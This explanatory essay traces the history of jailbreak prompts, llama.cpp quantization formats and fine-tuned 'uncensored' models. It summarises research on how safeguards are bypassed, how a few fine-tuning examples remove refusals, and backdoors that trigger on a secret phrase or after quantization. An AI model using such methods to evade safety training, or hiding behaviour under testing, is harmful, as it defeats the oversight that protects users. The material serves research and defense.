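Researchers had known since 2013 that carefully designed inputs can fool neural networks. Inie and colleagues recall a well-known demonstration in which changes too small for a person to notice made a network label an image as an ostrich. A large literature on such "adversarial examples" followed, covering text as well as images.

Laboratories had also attacked their own language models before ChatGPT came out. *Automated adversarial red-teaming for evaluating robustness in LLM-based recommender systems* summarises two of the main efforts, both from 2022. Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another, and Ganguli and colleagues, at Anthropic, recruited a crowd to attack models of different sizes. Some of Anthropic's models had already had safety training, so people working for a laboratory were probably the first to get harmful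 answers out of a model trained to avoid them.

Jailbreak prompts differed from the adversarial examples studied in earlier research. An adversarial example causes a mistake, such as a wrong label, while a jailbreak prompt gets the model to use an ability it already has. Jailbreak prompts are also usually readable, and the same text can work with hundreds of different requests, whereas many adversarial examples work for only one input and mean nothing to a human reader. Altering images to fool a model takes technical skill, but people without that skill can write a jailbreak prompt or copy someone else's.

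*Jailbroken* tested GPT-4 and Claude on 32 requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected, or close versions of them, in their own exercises. The companies had used such examples to guide safety training, yet for every request at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude. The companies had a good idea of what people would request but had not covered the many ways of asking for it.

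OpenAI expected outsiders to find some of its models' failures. In 2023 its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that exposing GPT-4 to attacks in the real world had been "a great practice run for practical AI alignment". The company was using the public's discoveries to improve its models, much as the professional red team had used Twitter.

### Safeguards in 2025 and 2026

Some safeguards have become much stronger. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts searched each system for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and tested it on biological misuse. The earlier system took them ten minutes because they could use a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack,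 and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. Companies had improved their safety training, added separate models to monitor conversations, and put more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

Even so, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) reports that getting past safeguards took about five hours of work for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, partly because anyone with the weights can undo refusal training by training the model further.

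These results support two of the predictions from 2023. Wei and colleagues had argued that making models larger would not by itself make them safer, and the UK AI Security Institute found that differences in general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. Wei and colleagues had also warned that a filter less capable than the model it guards would miss some attacks. The institute describes the same problem with monitoring models that cannot read a language or encoding the main model understands.

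By 2026, companies differed widely in how well their models resisted jailbreaks. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but testers broke the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a jailbreak made for an earlier DeepSeek model, and already public before DeepSeek-V4-Pro was released, worked unchanged on the new model. Casual users are much less likely to find a working jailbreak before specialists do when the developer has invested heavily in safeguards.

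Specialists can still miss jailbreaks. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, government bodies, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after launch, the US government forced the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a disputed jailbreak (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic described the bypass as narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said it suspected that no model could yet resist every jailbreak.

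If some bypass always exists, developers and governments need a way to judge how serious each one is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system. It grades a jailbreak by the capabilities it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

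## Compressing models to run on home computers, 2023–2025

Unlike step-by-step prompts and jailbreak prompts, quantization changes the model itself, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory. Researchers had published the main methods by the end of 2022, although von Hippel's account suggests that amateurs should have led in this area. Hobbyists made quantized models run on ordinary computers in 2023 and then improved the file formats, testing their changes in public.

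### What researchers had by the end of 2022

Developers usually stored weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, took up 350 GB. A top data-centre graphics card of the time typically had 80 GB of memory.

In August 2022 Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues introduced LLM.int8(), which halved the memory needed to run a large model. In large models, a few positions in the internal state hold values far bigger than the rest, and rounding those values coarsely ruins the output. LLM.int8() keeps the arithmetic for those positions in 16 bits and does the rest, more than 99.9 percent of the total, in 8 bits. A model with 175 billion weights performed as well after the conversion as before it.

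Two months later, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues used GPTQ to compress models to 3 or 4 bits per weight. Their program runs a small sample of text through the model, then rounds the weights a few at a time. After each step, it adjusts the remaining weights to cancel as much of the rounding error as possible. It compressed a 175-billion-weight model in about four hours on one graphics card, and the compressed model could also run on one card.

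In December 2022 Dettmers and Zettlemoyer published *The case for 4-bit precision*, based on more than 35,000 experiments. They found that, for a given amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits almost always beats a smaller one at higher precision. They also found that rounding weights in small blocks helps, and the hobbyists' formats do this too.

### llama.cpp, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. According to Meta's figures, quoted in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta meant to give the weights only to approved researchers, but a copy leaked online in early March.

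Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, had already written a program that ran OpenAI's speech-recognition model on ordinary computers. On 10 March he created the llama.cpp repository to do the same for LLaMA. In its first README, he said the goal was to run the model at 4 bits on a MacBook, and added, "This was hacked in an evening - I have no idea if it works correctly."

The next day, Willison (2023) reported in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp* that the smallest model took up just 4 GB after quantization and ran on his laptop. Four-bit models already existed, but Gerganov had written a small program that ran one on a computer's main processor, with no other software to install. Willison later credited the program with making it possible to run language models on consumer hardware.

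Gerganov founded a company around the project in June 2023, so he counts as an amateur only for the first few months. Contributors also knew that research existed, since by 22 March they were recommending papers on four-bit neural networks to one another.

### Rounding a block of weights

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so a program cannot simply cut each weight down to four bits and keep its size. Instead, llama.cpp's simplest format divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one shared number, the scale, with each block. The early procedure was:

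1. Find the weight furthest from zero and divide its size by 7. The result is the scale.
2. Divide every weight in the block by the scale and round to the nearest whole number, which must lie between −7 and 7.
3. Store the whole numbers and the scale.
4. When the model runs, multiply each whole number by the scale to get an approximate weight.

For example, a block of only four weights might contain 0.12, −0.50, 0.33 and 0.07. The scale is 0.50/7, or about 0.0714. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 1.68, −7, 4.62 and 0.98, which round to 2, −7, 5 and 1. Multiplying these integers by the scale gives 0.143, −0.500, 0.357 and 0.071. This recovers the largest weight exactly, and the others can be off by at most half the scale, about 0.036.

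Small blocks limit the damage from unusually large weights, because a large weight makes rounding less precise only for the few others in its block. If this block also contained a weight of 5.00, the scale would be 0.714, and the four original weights would round to 0, −1, 0 and 0.

Every block has to carry its own scale, though. With a 16-bit scale, 32 weights cost

(32 × 4 + 16) / 32 = 4.5 bits each

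A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 3.9 GB at 4.5 bits. The first version of llama.cpp's four-bit format used a 32-bit scale, which brought the total to 5 bits per weight. llama.cpp changed its four-bit formats twice in May 2023, and users had to quantize their old models again.

Compressing a model also makes it faster. To generate one token, a computer has to read nearly all the weights of a model like LLaMA from memory, and on a home computer this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A machine that reads 100 GB per second could generate at most about 7 tokens per second with the 14 GB version, but about 25 with the 3.9 GB one.

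### Spending bits unevenly

Iwan Kawrakow, who writes on GitHub as ikawrakow, designed most of the later formats. The llama.cpp developers had found that blocks of 16 weights gave better results than blocks of 32, which suggested trying 8. But a 16-bit scale for only eight weights adds 2 bits to each, for a total of 6. In April 2023 ikawrakow, in *QX_4 quantization*, proposed quantizing the scales as well. He grouped 16 blocks of eight weights into a "super-block", stored each block's scale in 8 bits, and added one 16-bit number to convert all 16 scales to their proper size:

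4 + 8/8 + 16/128 = 5.125 bits per weight

The gain was largest at very low precision. An earlier 2-bit format had given LLaMA 7B a perplexity of 10.63, and the new one gave it 8.36. Kawrakow had kept 16-bit precision for the matrix that turns the final internal state into token probabilities. When he quantized that too, perplexity rose to 9.01. At 3 bits, the same change raised it only from 6.36 to 6.44. Some parts of a model evidently needed more precision than others, at least at very low precision overall.

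His figures also fit what Dettmers and Zettlemoyer had found. The 13-billion-parameter model at 2 bits had a larger file than the 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but its perplexity was worse, at 6.74 compared with 6.14.

In June 2023 llama.cpp adopted k-quants, a family of formats built on super-blocks. These could be combined in mixtures that gave some matrices more bits than others. In the popular Q4_K_M mixture, according to the model publisher datatab, half of the matrices of two kinds get 6 bits, and nearly everything else gets 4. One kind helps determine what information passes from one token to another, and the other writes the results of a layer's second stage back into the internal state. Including the scales, the mixture averages 4.84 bits per weight on Llama 2 7B, according to llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation.

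The table shows how much quality LLaMA 7B lost in several formats. The figures come from a list that llama.cpp's quantizing program printed and a user posted in the discussion of *SOTA 3-bit quants* (ikawrakow, 2024). Sizes are in gibibytes (GiB), each about 7 percent larger than a gigabyte.

| Format | Size (GiB) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 13.00 | – |
| Q8_0 | 6.70 | 0.0004 |
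| Q6_K | 5.15 | −0.0008 |
| Q5_K_M | 4.45 | 0.0122 |
| Q4_K_M | 3.80 | 0.0532 |
| Q4_K_S | 3.59 | 0.0992 |
| Q4_0 (simple blocks) | 3.56 | 0.2166 |
| Q3_K_M | 3.07 | 0.2496 |
| Q2_K | 2.63 | 0.6717 |

Q4_K_M loses about a quarter as much as the simple format and takes up only 7 percent more space. The tiny improvement at 6 bits is almost certainly noise.

Developers chose the mixtures largely by trial and error. In August 2023 they gave the same two kinds of matrix extra bits in the first two layers. According to llama.cpp's *Quantization imrovements for k_quants*, this made one 4-bit version of Llama 2 less than 1 percent larger and lowered its perplexity from 6.00 to 5.91. The original LLaMA improved much less. Favouring early layers plausibly helps because an error there passes through every later layer, but nobody derived the rule from a theory. In *explanation of the choice behind selective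 quantization + IQ quant grid*, a user describes the code that assigns the bits as full of "empirical heuristics".

The k-quants therefore resemble the Cornish engines, which improved steadily without a theory to explain the gains. The k-quant measurements were better controlled, however, because developers could quantize the same model in two ways and test both on the same text. They measured many changes this way before anyone else used them.

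### Finding the weights that matter

In January 2024 Kawrakow added a tool that uses sample text to decide where accuracy matters most. Each weight multiplies some number x from the internal state. If rounding changes the weight by e, the result changes by e × x, so an error matters more where x is usually large. The tool runs the model on sample text and records the average of x² for each input, a record called an importance matrix. The quantizing program then looks for a scale that keeps the following sum small (in simplified form):

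Σ (average of x²) × (original weight − rounded weight)²

A scale of 0.066 would turn the block's four weights into 0.132, −0.528, 0.330 and 0.066. That makes 0.33 exact but moves −0.50 by 0.028, whereas the old scale kept −0.50 exact and moved 0.33 by 0.027. The program should keep the old scale if the sample text mostly produces large inputs to the −0.50 weight, and switch if it mostly produces them for the 0.33 weight.

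Researchers had this idea first as well. GPTQ already used sample text to judge rounding errors, and it also accounted for how the inputs vary together, which the importance matrix does not. In June 2023, a team led by Ji Lin published AWQ, which protects the weights that receive the largest inputs.

A user's test, *qwen3 4b lowram bench*, measures the matrix's effect at a fixed file size. The unquantized model, Qwen3 4B, had a perplexity of 13.43. Quantizing it to 3 bits raised perplexity to 15.66 without the matrix and 14.82 with it, so the matrix removed more than a third of the increase. Quantizing to 4 bits raised perplexity by only 0.30 without the matrix and 0.25 with it.

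Kawrakow also built 2-bit and 3-bit formats that round several weights together. His 3-bit format has a table of 256 patterns, each giving the sizes of four weights, and stores the number of the closest pattern for every four weights. Eight such numbers cover 32 weights and take 64 bits. The format allows only an even number of minus signs in each group of eight weights, so seven signs determine the eighth, and the signs for all 32 weights take 28 bits. A 4-bit scale brings the total to 96 bits, or 3 per weight, and the super-block's own scale adds a sixteenth of a bit per weight. The idea of using such patterns also came from research. *2-bit LLMs*, a collection of compressed models, describes llama.cpp's method as inspired by QuIP#, an academic technique.

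When a user suggested adopting another academic method, AQLM, ikawrakow compared it with his own format. AQLM's paper reported a perplexity of 5.46 for Llama 2 7B at 3 bits, and his format had 5.37. But llama.cpp calculates perplexity in a way that gives results about 3 percent lower, so he judged AQLM equal or perhaps slightly better. His format took a minute and a half to produce on a home computer's processor, while AQLM needed a training run on a graphics card. He had knowingly given up some accuracy so that llama.cpp's users could compress whatever model they liked.

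Von Hippel would expect this kind of difference, although it concerns the later refinements and not the basic invention. The researchers wanted the lowest error for a given number of bits, while the hobbyists also had to keep converting new models on the machines they owned.

### How far to trust the figures

Kawrakow's tables are easy to misread in places. One user was puzzled that a 2-bit version of Mistral 7B seemed to have a lower perplexity than the new 3-bit one, 5.82 against 6.06. Kawrakow had measured the 2-bit version with 4,096 tokens of context and the 3-bit version with 512. With 4,096 tokens, the 3-bit version scored 5.07.

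In *Quantization improvements for k_quants* (2023), ikawrakow found that a changed default setting had raised the perplexity of even the unquantized 16-bit Llama 2 13B from 5.10 to 5.12. That increase is larger than the entire loss from quantizing LLaMA 7B to Q5_K_M in the table.

Other users caught some of the errors. In January 2024, ikawrakow wrote in *Add Q3_K_XS* that recent changes, including the importance matrix, had cut the perplexity of one 3-bit version of Llama 2 70B from 3.78 to 3.66. Another contributor, Nexesenex, pointed out that the 3.78 figure left out the improvements made the previous August. The figure came from ikawrakow's out-of-date notes, and he posted a corrected graph.

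A more persistent problem is that he often made the importance matrix from one part of a collection of Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity on another, so the sample text matched the test unusually well. Someone who wants the model for programming or another language may gain less.

Perplexity can also stay about the same when a model's predictions change, because improvements on some tokens can cancel out losses on others. Another llama.cpp test therefore compares the quantized model with the original token by token. It records how the probability of each correct token changes, and how often both models give the highest probability to the same token. Quantization has mostly added noise if the probabilities rise about as often as they fall, but it has made the model worse if they fall much further than they rise.

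Trying a few prompts is a poor substitute for such tests. In *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*, Kawrakow recorded that a faulty version of the 2-bit k-quant had given reasonable replies with the 7-billion-parameter model. He noticed the bug only when larger models produced nonsense. After the release, at8u told a publisher of quantized models in *Hewwo!* that some of the new files produced gibberish. The format did not yet work with certain models, and the publisher deleted the affected files.

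Academic tests of these formats came much later. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) compares 13 llama.cpp formats, from 3 to 8 bits, all converted from the same 16-bit file of Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers measured speed, perplexity and performance on standard benchmarks. They tested the 2023 formats without importance matrices, the main refinement of 2024.

### DeepSeek-R1 at under two bits

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. Within days, Unsloth, a company that makes software for training models, had compressed it from 720 GB to 131 GB, according to Weights & Biases' *Unsloth unveils 1.58 bit DeepSeek R1*. Unsloth's staff were professionals, but they relied on the hobbyists' tools. Three of their four compressed versions used llama.cpp's importance matrix (Unsloth, 2025).

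R1 divides most of its weights among many "experts" and uses only a few experts for each token. Unsloth cut most of the expert weights to about 1.58 bits each and kept more sensitive parts at higher precision. To test the result, its staff asked the model to program a game in which a bird flies between pipes, and rated each program out of 10 on features such as a working score and a way to quit.

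Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* reports scores of 7 and 7.25 for the first two programs that the 131 GB version generated. The Chinese edition, *DeepSeek-R1 动态 1.58 位*, adds a third program, which scored 6.5. Using the same random seed as the first attempt, a version of almost the same size made without protecting the sensitive parts endlessly repeated one misspelt phrase and scored zero.

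The contrast is good evidence that the distribution of bits across the model matters, but the scores overstate how well the compressed model did. Each of its three programs contained a stray error that stopped it from starting, so all three scored zero for being runnable. The comments on how the games played suggest that somebody fixed the errors first. Three attempts at one game are also weak evidence of how well R1 kept its abilities in mathematics or science.

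### When the compressed model behaves differently

Rounding usually makes a model slightly worse without pushing it toward any particular behavior. But someone who publishes a model can exploit the rounding. *Mind the Gap* (2025) showed that a model can behave normally at full precision and then misbehave once a user converts it to one of llama.cpp's formats. The same ETH Zurich group had shown in 2024 that simpler methods, including LLM.int8(), had a similar weakness.

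In one test in *Mind the Gap*, the measure of unwanted behaviour rose from 0.4 at full precision to 66.5 in a 6-bit format. Two ordinary benchmark scores fell only slightly, from 65.0 to 64.4 and from 51 to 49, so a user who checked only whether the compressed model was still competent would not have noticed the change.

These attacks show that the results of a safety test on the original weights may not hold for the quantized file people run, so anyone relying on that file needs to test it directly. Because the attacks were deliberate, they are not evidence that ordinary quantization makes models dangerous.

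### Who can run a capable model

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight, plus some room for the text it is processing. Going from 16 bits to 4.5 cuts the requirement by a factor of about three and a half. In March 2023, within weeks of LLaMA's release, this meant a good laptop could run a model that Meta rated above GPT-3, which had come out less than three years earlier as a service running on OpenAI's computers. Running such a model therefore did not require a data centre and was not limited to a few organisations. The smaller memory requirement also later let hobbyists experiment with the layers of large models at home.

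Quantization does not make it cheap to train a large model from scratch. A model that fits on a home computer may also still run too slowly to be much use. Unsloth said its smallest version of R1 would run on a machine with 20 GB of memory, but very slowly, and recommended at least 80 GB.

By 2026 some developers were publishing their models at about 4 bits, which left less room to shrink them further. The release of DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 4.33 bits per weight, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 GGUF* calculates that an 8-bit version would nearly double the file size without restoring any lost detail. Moonshot's official release of Kimi K2.6 was also 4-bit, according to *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*.

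The largest open-weight models have also outgrown home computers. A version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with most weights in a 2-bit format still takes 865 GiB, down from 1,454 GiB, according to *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026). Another publisher's *Kimi K3 GGUF* shrinks the model to 503 GiB, partly by removing some experts, but raises perplexity from 1.35 to 1.96. The original score is so low that the model has probably memorised much of the test text, which makes it hard to judge how much ability the smaller version lost.

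DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller recent model, runs without any loss from a 162 GB file, according to Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF*. That is too large for an ordinary laptop's memory, but an individual can buy a workstation with enough.

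## Fine-tuned models that no longer refuse, 2023–2026

By the spring of 2023, hobbyists were retraining open-weight chatbots as well as compressing them, and publishing versions that answered requests the ordinary versions declined. That autumn, researchers measured how easily fine-tuning removes refusals, and in June 2024 researchers published an explanation that had passed a test. Outsiders were ahead of researchers, as they had been with jailbreak prompts and as von Hippel's account predicts.

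### Hartford's models, May 2023

The best-known of these hobbyists was Eric Hartford, a programmer whom Microsoft had laid off in 2022. In May 2023 he released WizardLM-Uncensored, a new version of the open chatbot WizardLM. He was not the first, since he adapted work that others had already done on another chatbot. Thompson reported in *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (2023), a New York Times article, that ChatGPT had dazzled Hartford but frustrated him when it refused his questions.

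Many open chatbots of the time learned to refuse because their makers had fine-tuned a model such as Meta's LLaMA on answers collected from ChatGPT, some of which were refusals. Hartford trained his version without the refusals, so it was never taught to refuse. Most researchers later studied a different process, undoing refusal training that a model already has.

In his blog post *Uncensored Models*, Hartford gave four reasons for the project. First, ChatGPT's refusals reflect American culture and politics, and he thought every group deserved its own model. Second, refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it. Third, a program on his own computer should do what he asks, as his toaster does. Fourth, anyone who wants to build a different set of limits needs to start from a model without any. He agreed that popular public services should refuse dangerous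 requests.

Hartford's critics worried about what other people would do with such models. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Thompson that the chatbots "can and will say anything if left to their own devices". Gary Marcus warned that people could easily retrain a chatbot to spread a chosen lie in endless variations, according to a summary by the First Amendment Coalition. A reader of Hartford's post objected to his attempt to remove biased answers as well, because whoever decides which answers are biased may add a bias of their own.

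The toaster comparison works for the novelist but not for someone who uses a model to hurt other people. Hartford replied that users are responsible for what they do with a model, as they are with a knife or a car. He also told Thompson that nobody could stop such models, just as nobody could have stopped the printing press, although people might have delayed the press by a decade or two. A delay of that length would give others time to prepare. Hartford later asked GPT-4 to write a rebuttal. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he wrote that both sides had some validity but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

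The New York Times tried a few prompts on WizardLM-Uncensored. The model declined to explain how to build a bomb, but it offered several methods of harming people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs. ChatGPT refused similar prompts. The Times did not run a controlled test, which would have compared WizardLM-Uncensored with the ordinary WizardLM on many requests.

### Controlled tests, August to November 2023

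An early test of removing refusals from training examples measured the model's ability, not its safety. In August 2023, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues, in *The Poison of Alignment*, fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model twice on users' conversations with a chatbot app, once with the refusals and once without. The version without them scored between 4 and 33 percent higher on four benchmarks. The 33 percent gain came from solving only five more programming problems out of 164 (20 instead of 15), and Llama 2 had solved 23 before any of this fine-tuning. Removing the refusals also removed about a third of the examples, and the paper reports no repeat runs, so the result is weak evidence that refusals make a model less able.

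In October 2023, three teams tried to undo the refusal training of existing models. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used a small open-weight Llama 2 chatbot and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with answers, then tested it on 330 other requests that the companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers counted those that got a 5.

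In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight models from five organisations on 100 examples. They tested the models on 200 questions from three categories of harm that they had left out of the training examples. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chatbot, with 70 billion weights, and counted how many of 783 harmful requests it refused. Unlike Hartford, they kept their model and training examples private.

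| Study | Model | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 10 examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | under $0.20 |
| Qi and colleagues, 10 examples | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.3% | 50.0% | not given |
| Yang and colleagues, 100 examples | eight open-weight models | 0–25.5% | 98–99.5% | one hour on a graphics card |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 5% | 99.4% | under $200 |

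The percentages are not directly comparable because Qi and colleagues counted only the most harmful replies, while Lermen and colleagues counted every reply that was not a refusal. But the effects are so large that the choice of measure hardly matters. With 50 examples instead of 10, the small Llama 2 model also reached 80 percent.

The models kept their other abilities. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2 in *Shadow Alignment* averaged 55.8 on six benchmarks before the training and 55.1 after, and the 70-billion-weight model's score on a broad test of knowledge rose from 62 to 63 percent. Although Yang and colleagues trained only on English examples, one of their altered models answered 98.5 percent of the harmful questions in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French. In November, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) reported success rates of up to 95 percent with 340 examples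 on OpenAI's best model at the time.

Fine-tuning could weaken refusals even when nobody intended it to. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent with one and from 4.5 to 23.9 percent with the other. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to write better recipes may therefore publish a less safe model without knowing it.

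Testing a fine-tuned model does not always reveal that it will answer harmful requests. Qi and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer such requests only if they included a secret phrase. It gave harmful replies to 63.3 percent of requests with the phrase but only 4.2 percent of those without it, so it would look fairly safe in an ordinary test.

### Had researchers expected it?

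Researchers had foreseen the general danger. In November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues warned in *Self-Destructing Models* that a malicious person could adapt a general-purpose model to nearly any harmful use. They proposed training models to make such adaptation expensive. Peter Henderson also co-wrote the paper by Qi and colleagues, so at least one member of that team had already thought such misuse possible.

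Qi and colleagues wrote that a few examples were "surprisingly" enough to remove a model's refusals, even though developers had used thousands or millions for safety training. Meta does not seem to have planned for this. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) told other developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before deploying the chatbot. But Lermen and colleagues point out that the paper, which describes Meta's safety work in detail, does not discuss people who fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

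Hobbyists were therefore publishing models without refusals about five months before the October papers, although they had made them differently. None of the three papers cites Hartford. Yang and colleagues wrote that malicious people might secretly misuse open models in this way, "perhaps already", but hobbyists had been releasing such models publicly since the spring. Qi and colleagues did cite some amateur work, in the form of blog posts about jailbreak prompts.

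The order of events only partly supports LeCun's claim that use comes before explanation, because a warning came first, followed by use and then measurement. But the warning did not cover how many examples it would take or why, and people who wanted the models did not need that information.

### Why so little training is enough

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed one possible cause in *LIMA*, which came out in the same month as Hartford's model. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" was that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a raw model into an assistant, and they used only 1,000 to do so. Another small set should then be enough to change how the assistant responds, including whether it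 refuses.

Later work found the hypothesis too broad. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objected that its supporters had mainly tested conversational style, where a cosmetic change is enough, rather than skills such as mathematics. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of the training from the rest, and found that this part accounted for much of the effect, especially on safety, but not all of it. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the two sides had partly been arguing about different things because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely.

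A narrower explanation has better evidence. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They compared chatbots with the raw models from which developers had made them. At each position in a harmful answer, they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

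difference = Σ p(token, chatbot) × log [ p(token, chatbot) / p(token, raw model) ]

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. In a simplified case with only two possible openings, a refusal and an answer, the difference is about 2.65 if the chatbot gives the refusal a probability of 95 percent and the raw model gives it 5 percent. If both models give the same probabilities, the difference is zero. For the Llama and Gemma models the researchers tested, it was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chatbot's predictions were close to those of a model with no refusal training.

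The researchers then changed only the opening of the reply. The raw version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of their test requests. When they made it begin with a short apology and the start of a refusal, the figure fell to 2.1 percent, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. When they instead supplied the first part of a harmful answer, the chatbots' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than 50 percent as that part got longer. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' point about jailbreak prompts that a model is less likely to stop once it has started to answer.

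Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. When a model instead learns from ratings of its own replies, it soon learns to refuse from the first word, so it gets almost no practice at stopping halfway.

Fine-tuning undoes refusals so quickly because they depend mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. In one experiment, training on 100 harmful examples changed the predictions for those tokens most, and six updates to the weights raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. If this explanation is right, refusals that extend beyond the first few tokens should be harder to remove. The researchers tested this by training a model on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, and it often resisted several common attacks better.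 Limiting changes to the first tokens during fine-tuning also helped preserve refusals. June 2024 is therefore a reasonable date for the first explanation.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives further support. Its training method made harmful text less likely throughout an answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the effect was about 2.7 times as strong as that of a standard method. The resulting models were also more resistant when someone supplied the opening of a harmful answer.

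### How many such models exist

In 2024, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, published work on refusal that hobbyists then adopted. Usually, hobbyists used a technique before researchers explained it.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models without the usual refusals among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, but at least one had more than 2.5 million, so a typical model probably had far fewer than the average. A download also does not mean that anyone used the model or caused harm with it.

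The security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 quantized copies from January 2024 to early March 2026 (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). Three accounts had made 52 percent of the copies. The number of originals produced each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after automation made the work much easier in late 2025. Deleting an original does little to make a model unavailable, because other people hold the copies.

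Neither count is exact. 10a Labs used a language model to classify what it found and did not measure the classifier's error rate. A model labelled as no longer refusing may also still fail to comply. In a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs summarises, such models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests.

10a Labs also found 1,643 published programs that used or recommended these models. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, since they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Thirty percent of the programs used or recommended Hartford's later models. A company had commissioned a model from him, so he was not an amateur on that project by the definition used here.

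### What developers can do

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can check customers' examples or add safe ones of its own. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of safe behaviour with their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies fell from 91.8 to 23.0 percent, still far above the 1.8 percent measured before fine-tuning. This safeguard doesn't protect an open-weight model, because the person who downloads it chooses the examples.

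Lermen and colleagues urged developers to test what fine-tuning could do before releasing any weights. OpenAI ran such a test before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and described it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Its staff trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in both areas. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to release the models.

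A test like this can keep a developer from releasing a model that would be dangerous without its refusals, but it offers no protection once the weights are out. The test is also limited by the skill of the team that runs it, and outsiders can take as long as they like to find a better method.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing the refusals exposes less. In 2023, Yang and colleagues recommended filtering harmful text from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data without material related to biological threats. The models' other abilities did not suffer, and the models resisted relearning the knowledge even when trained further on 300 million tokens of text about such threats. But they could still use dangerous information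 supplied in the prompt, for instance from a web search.

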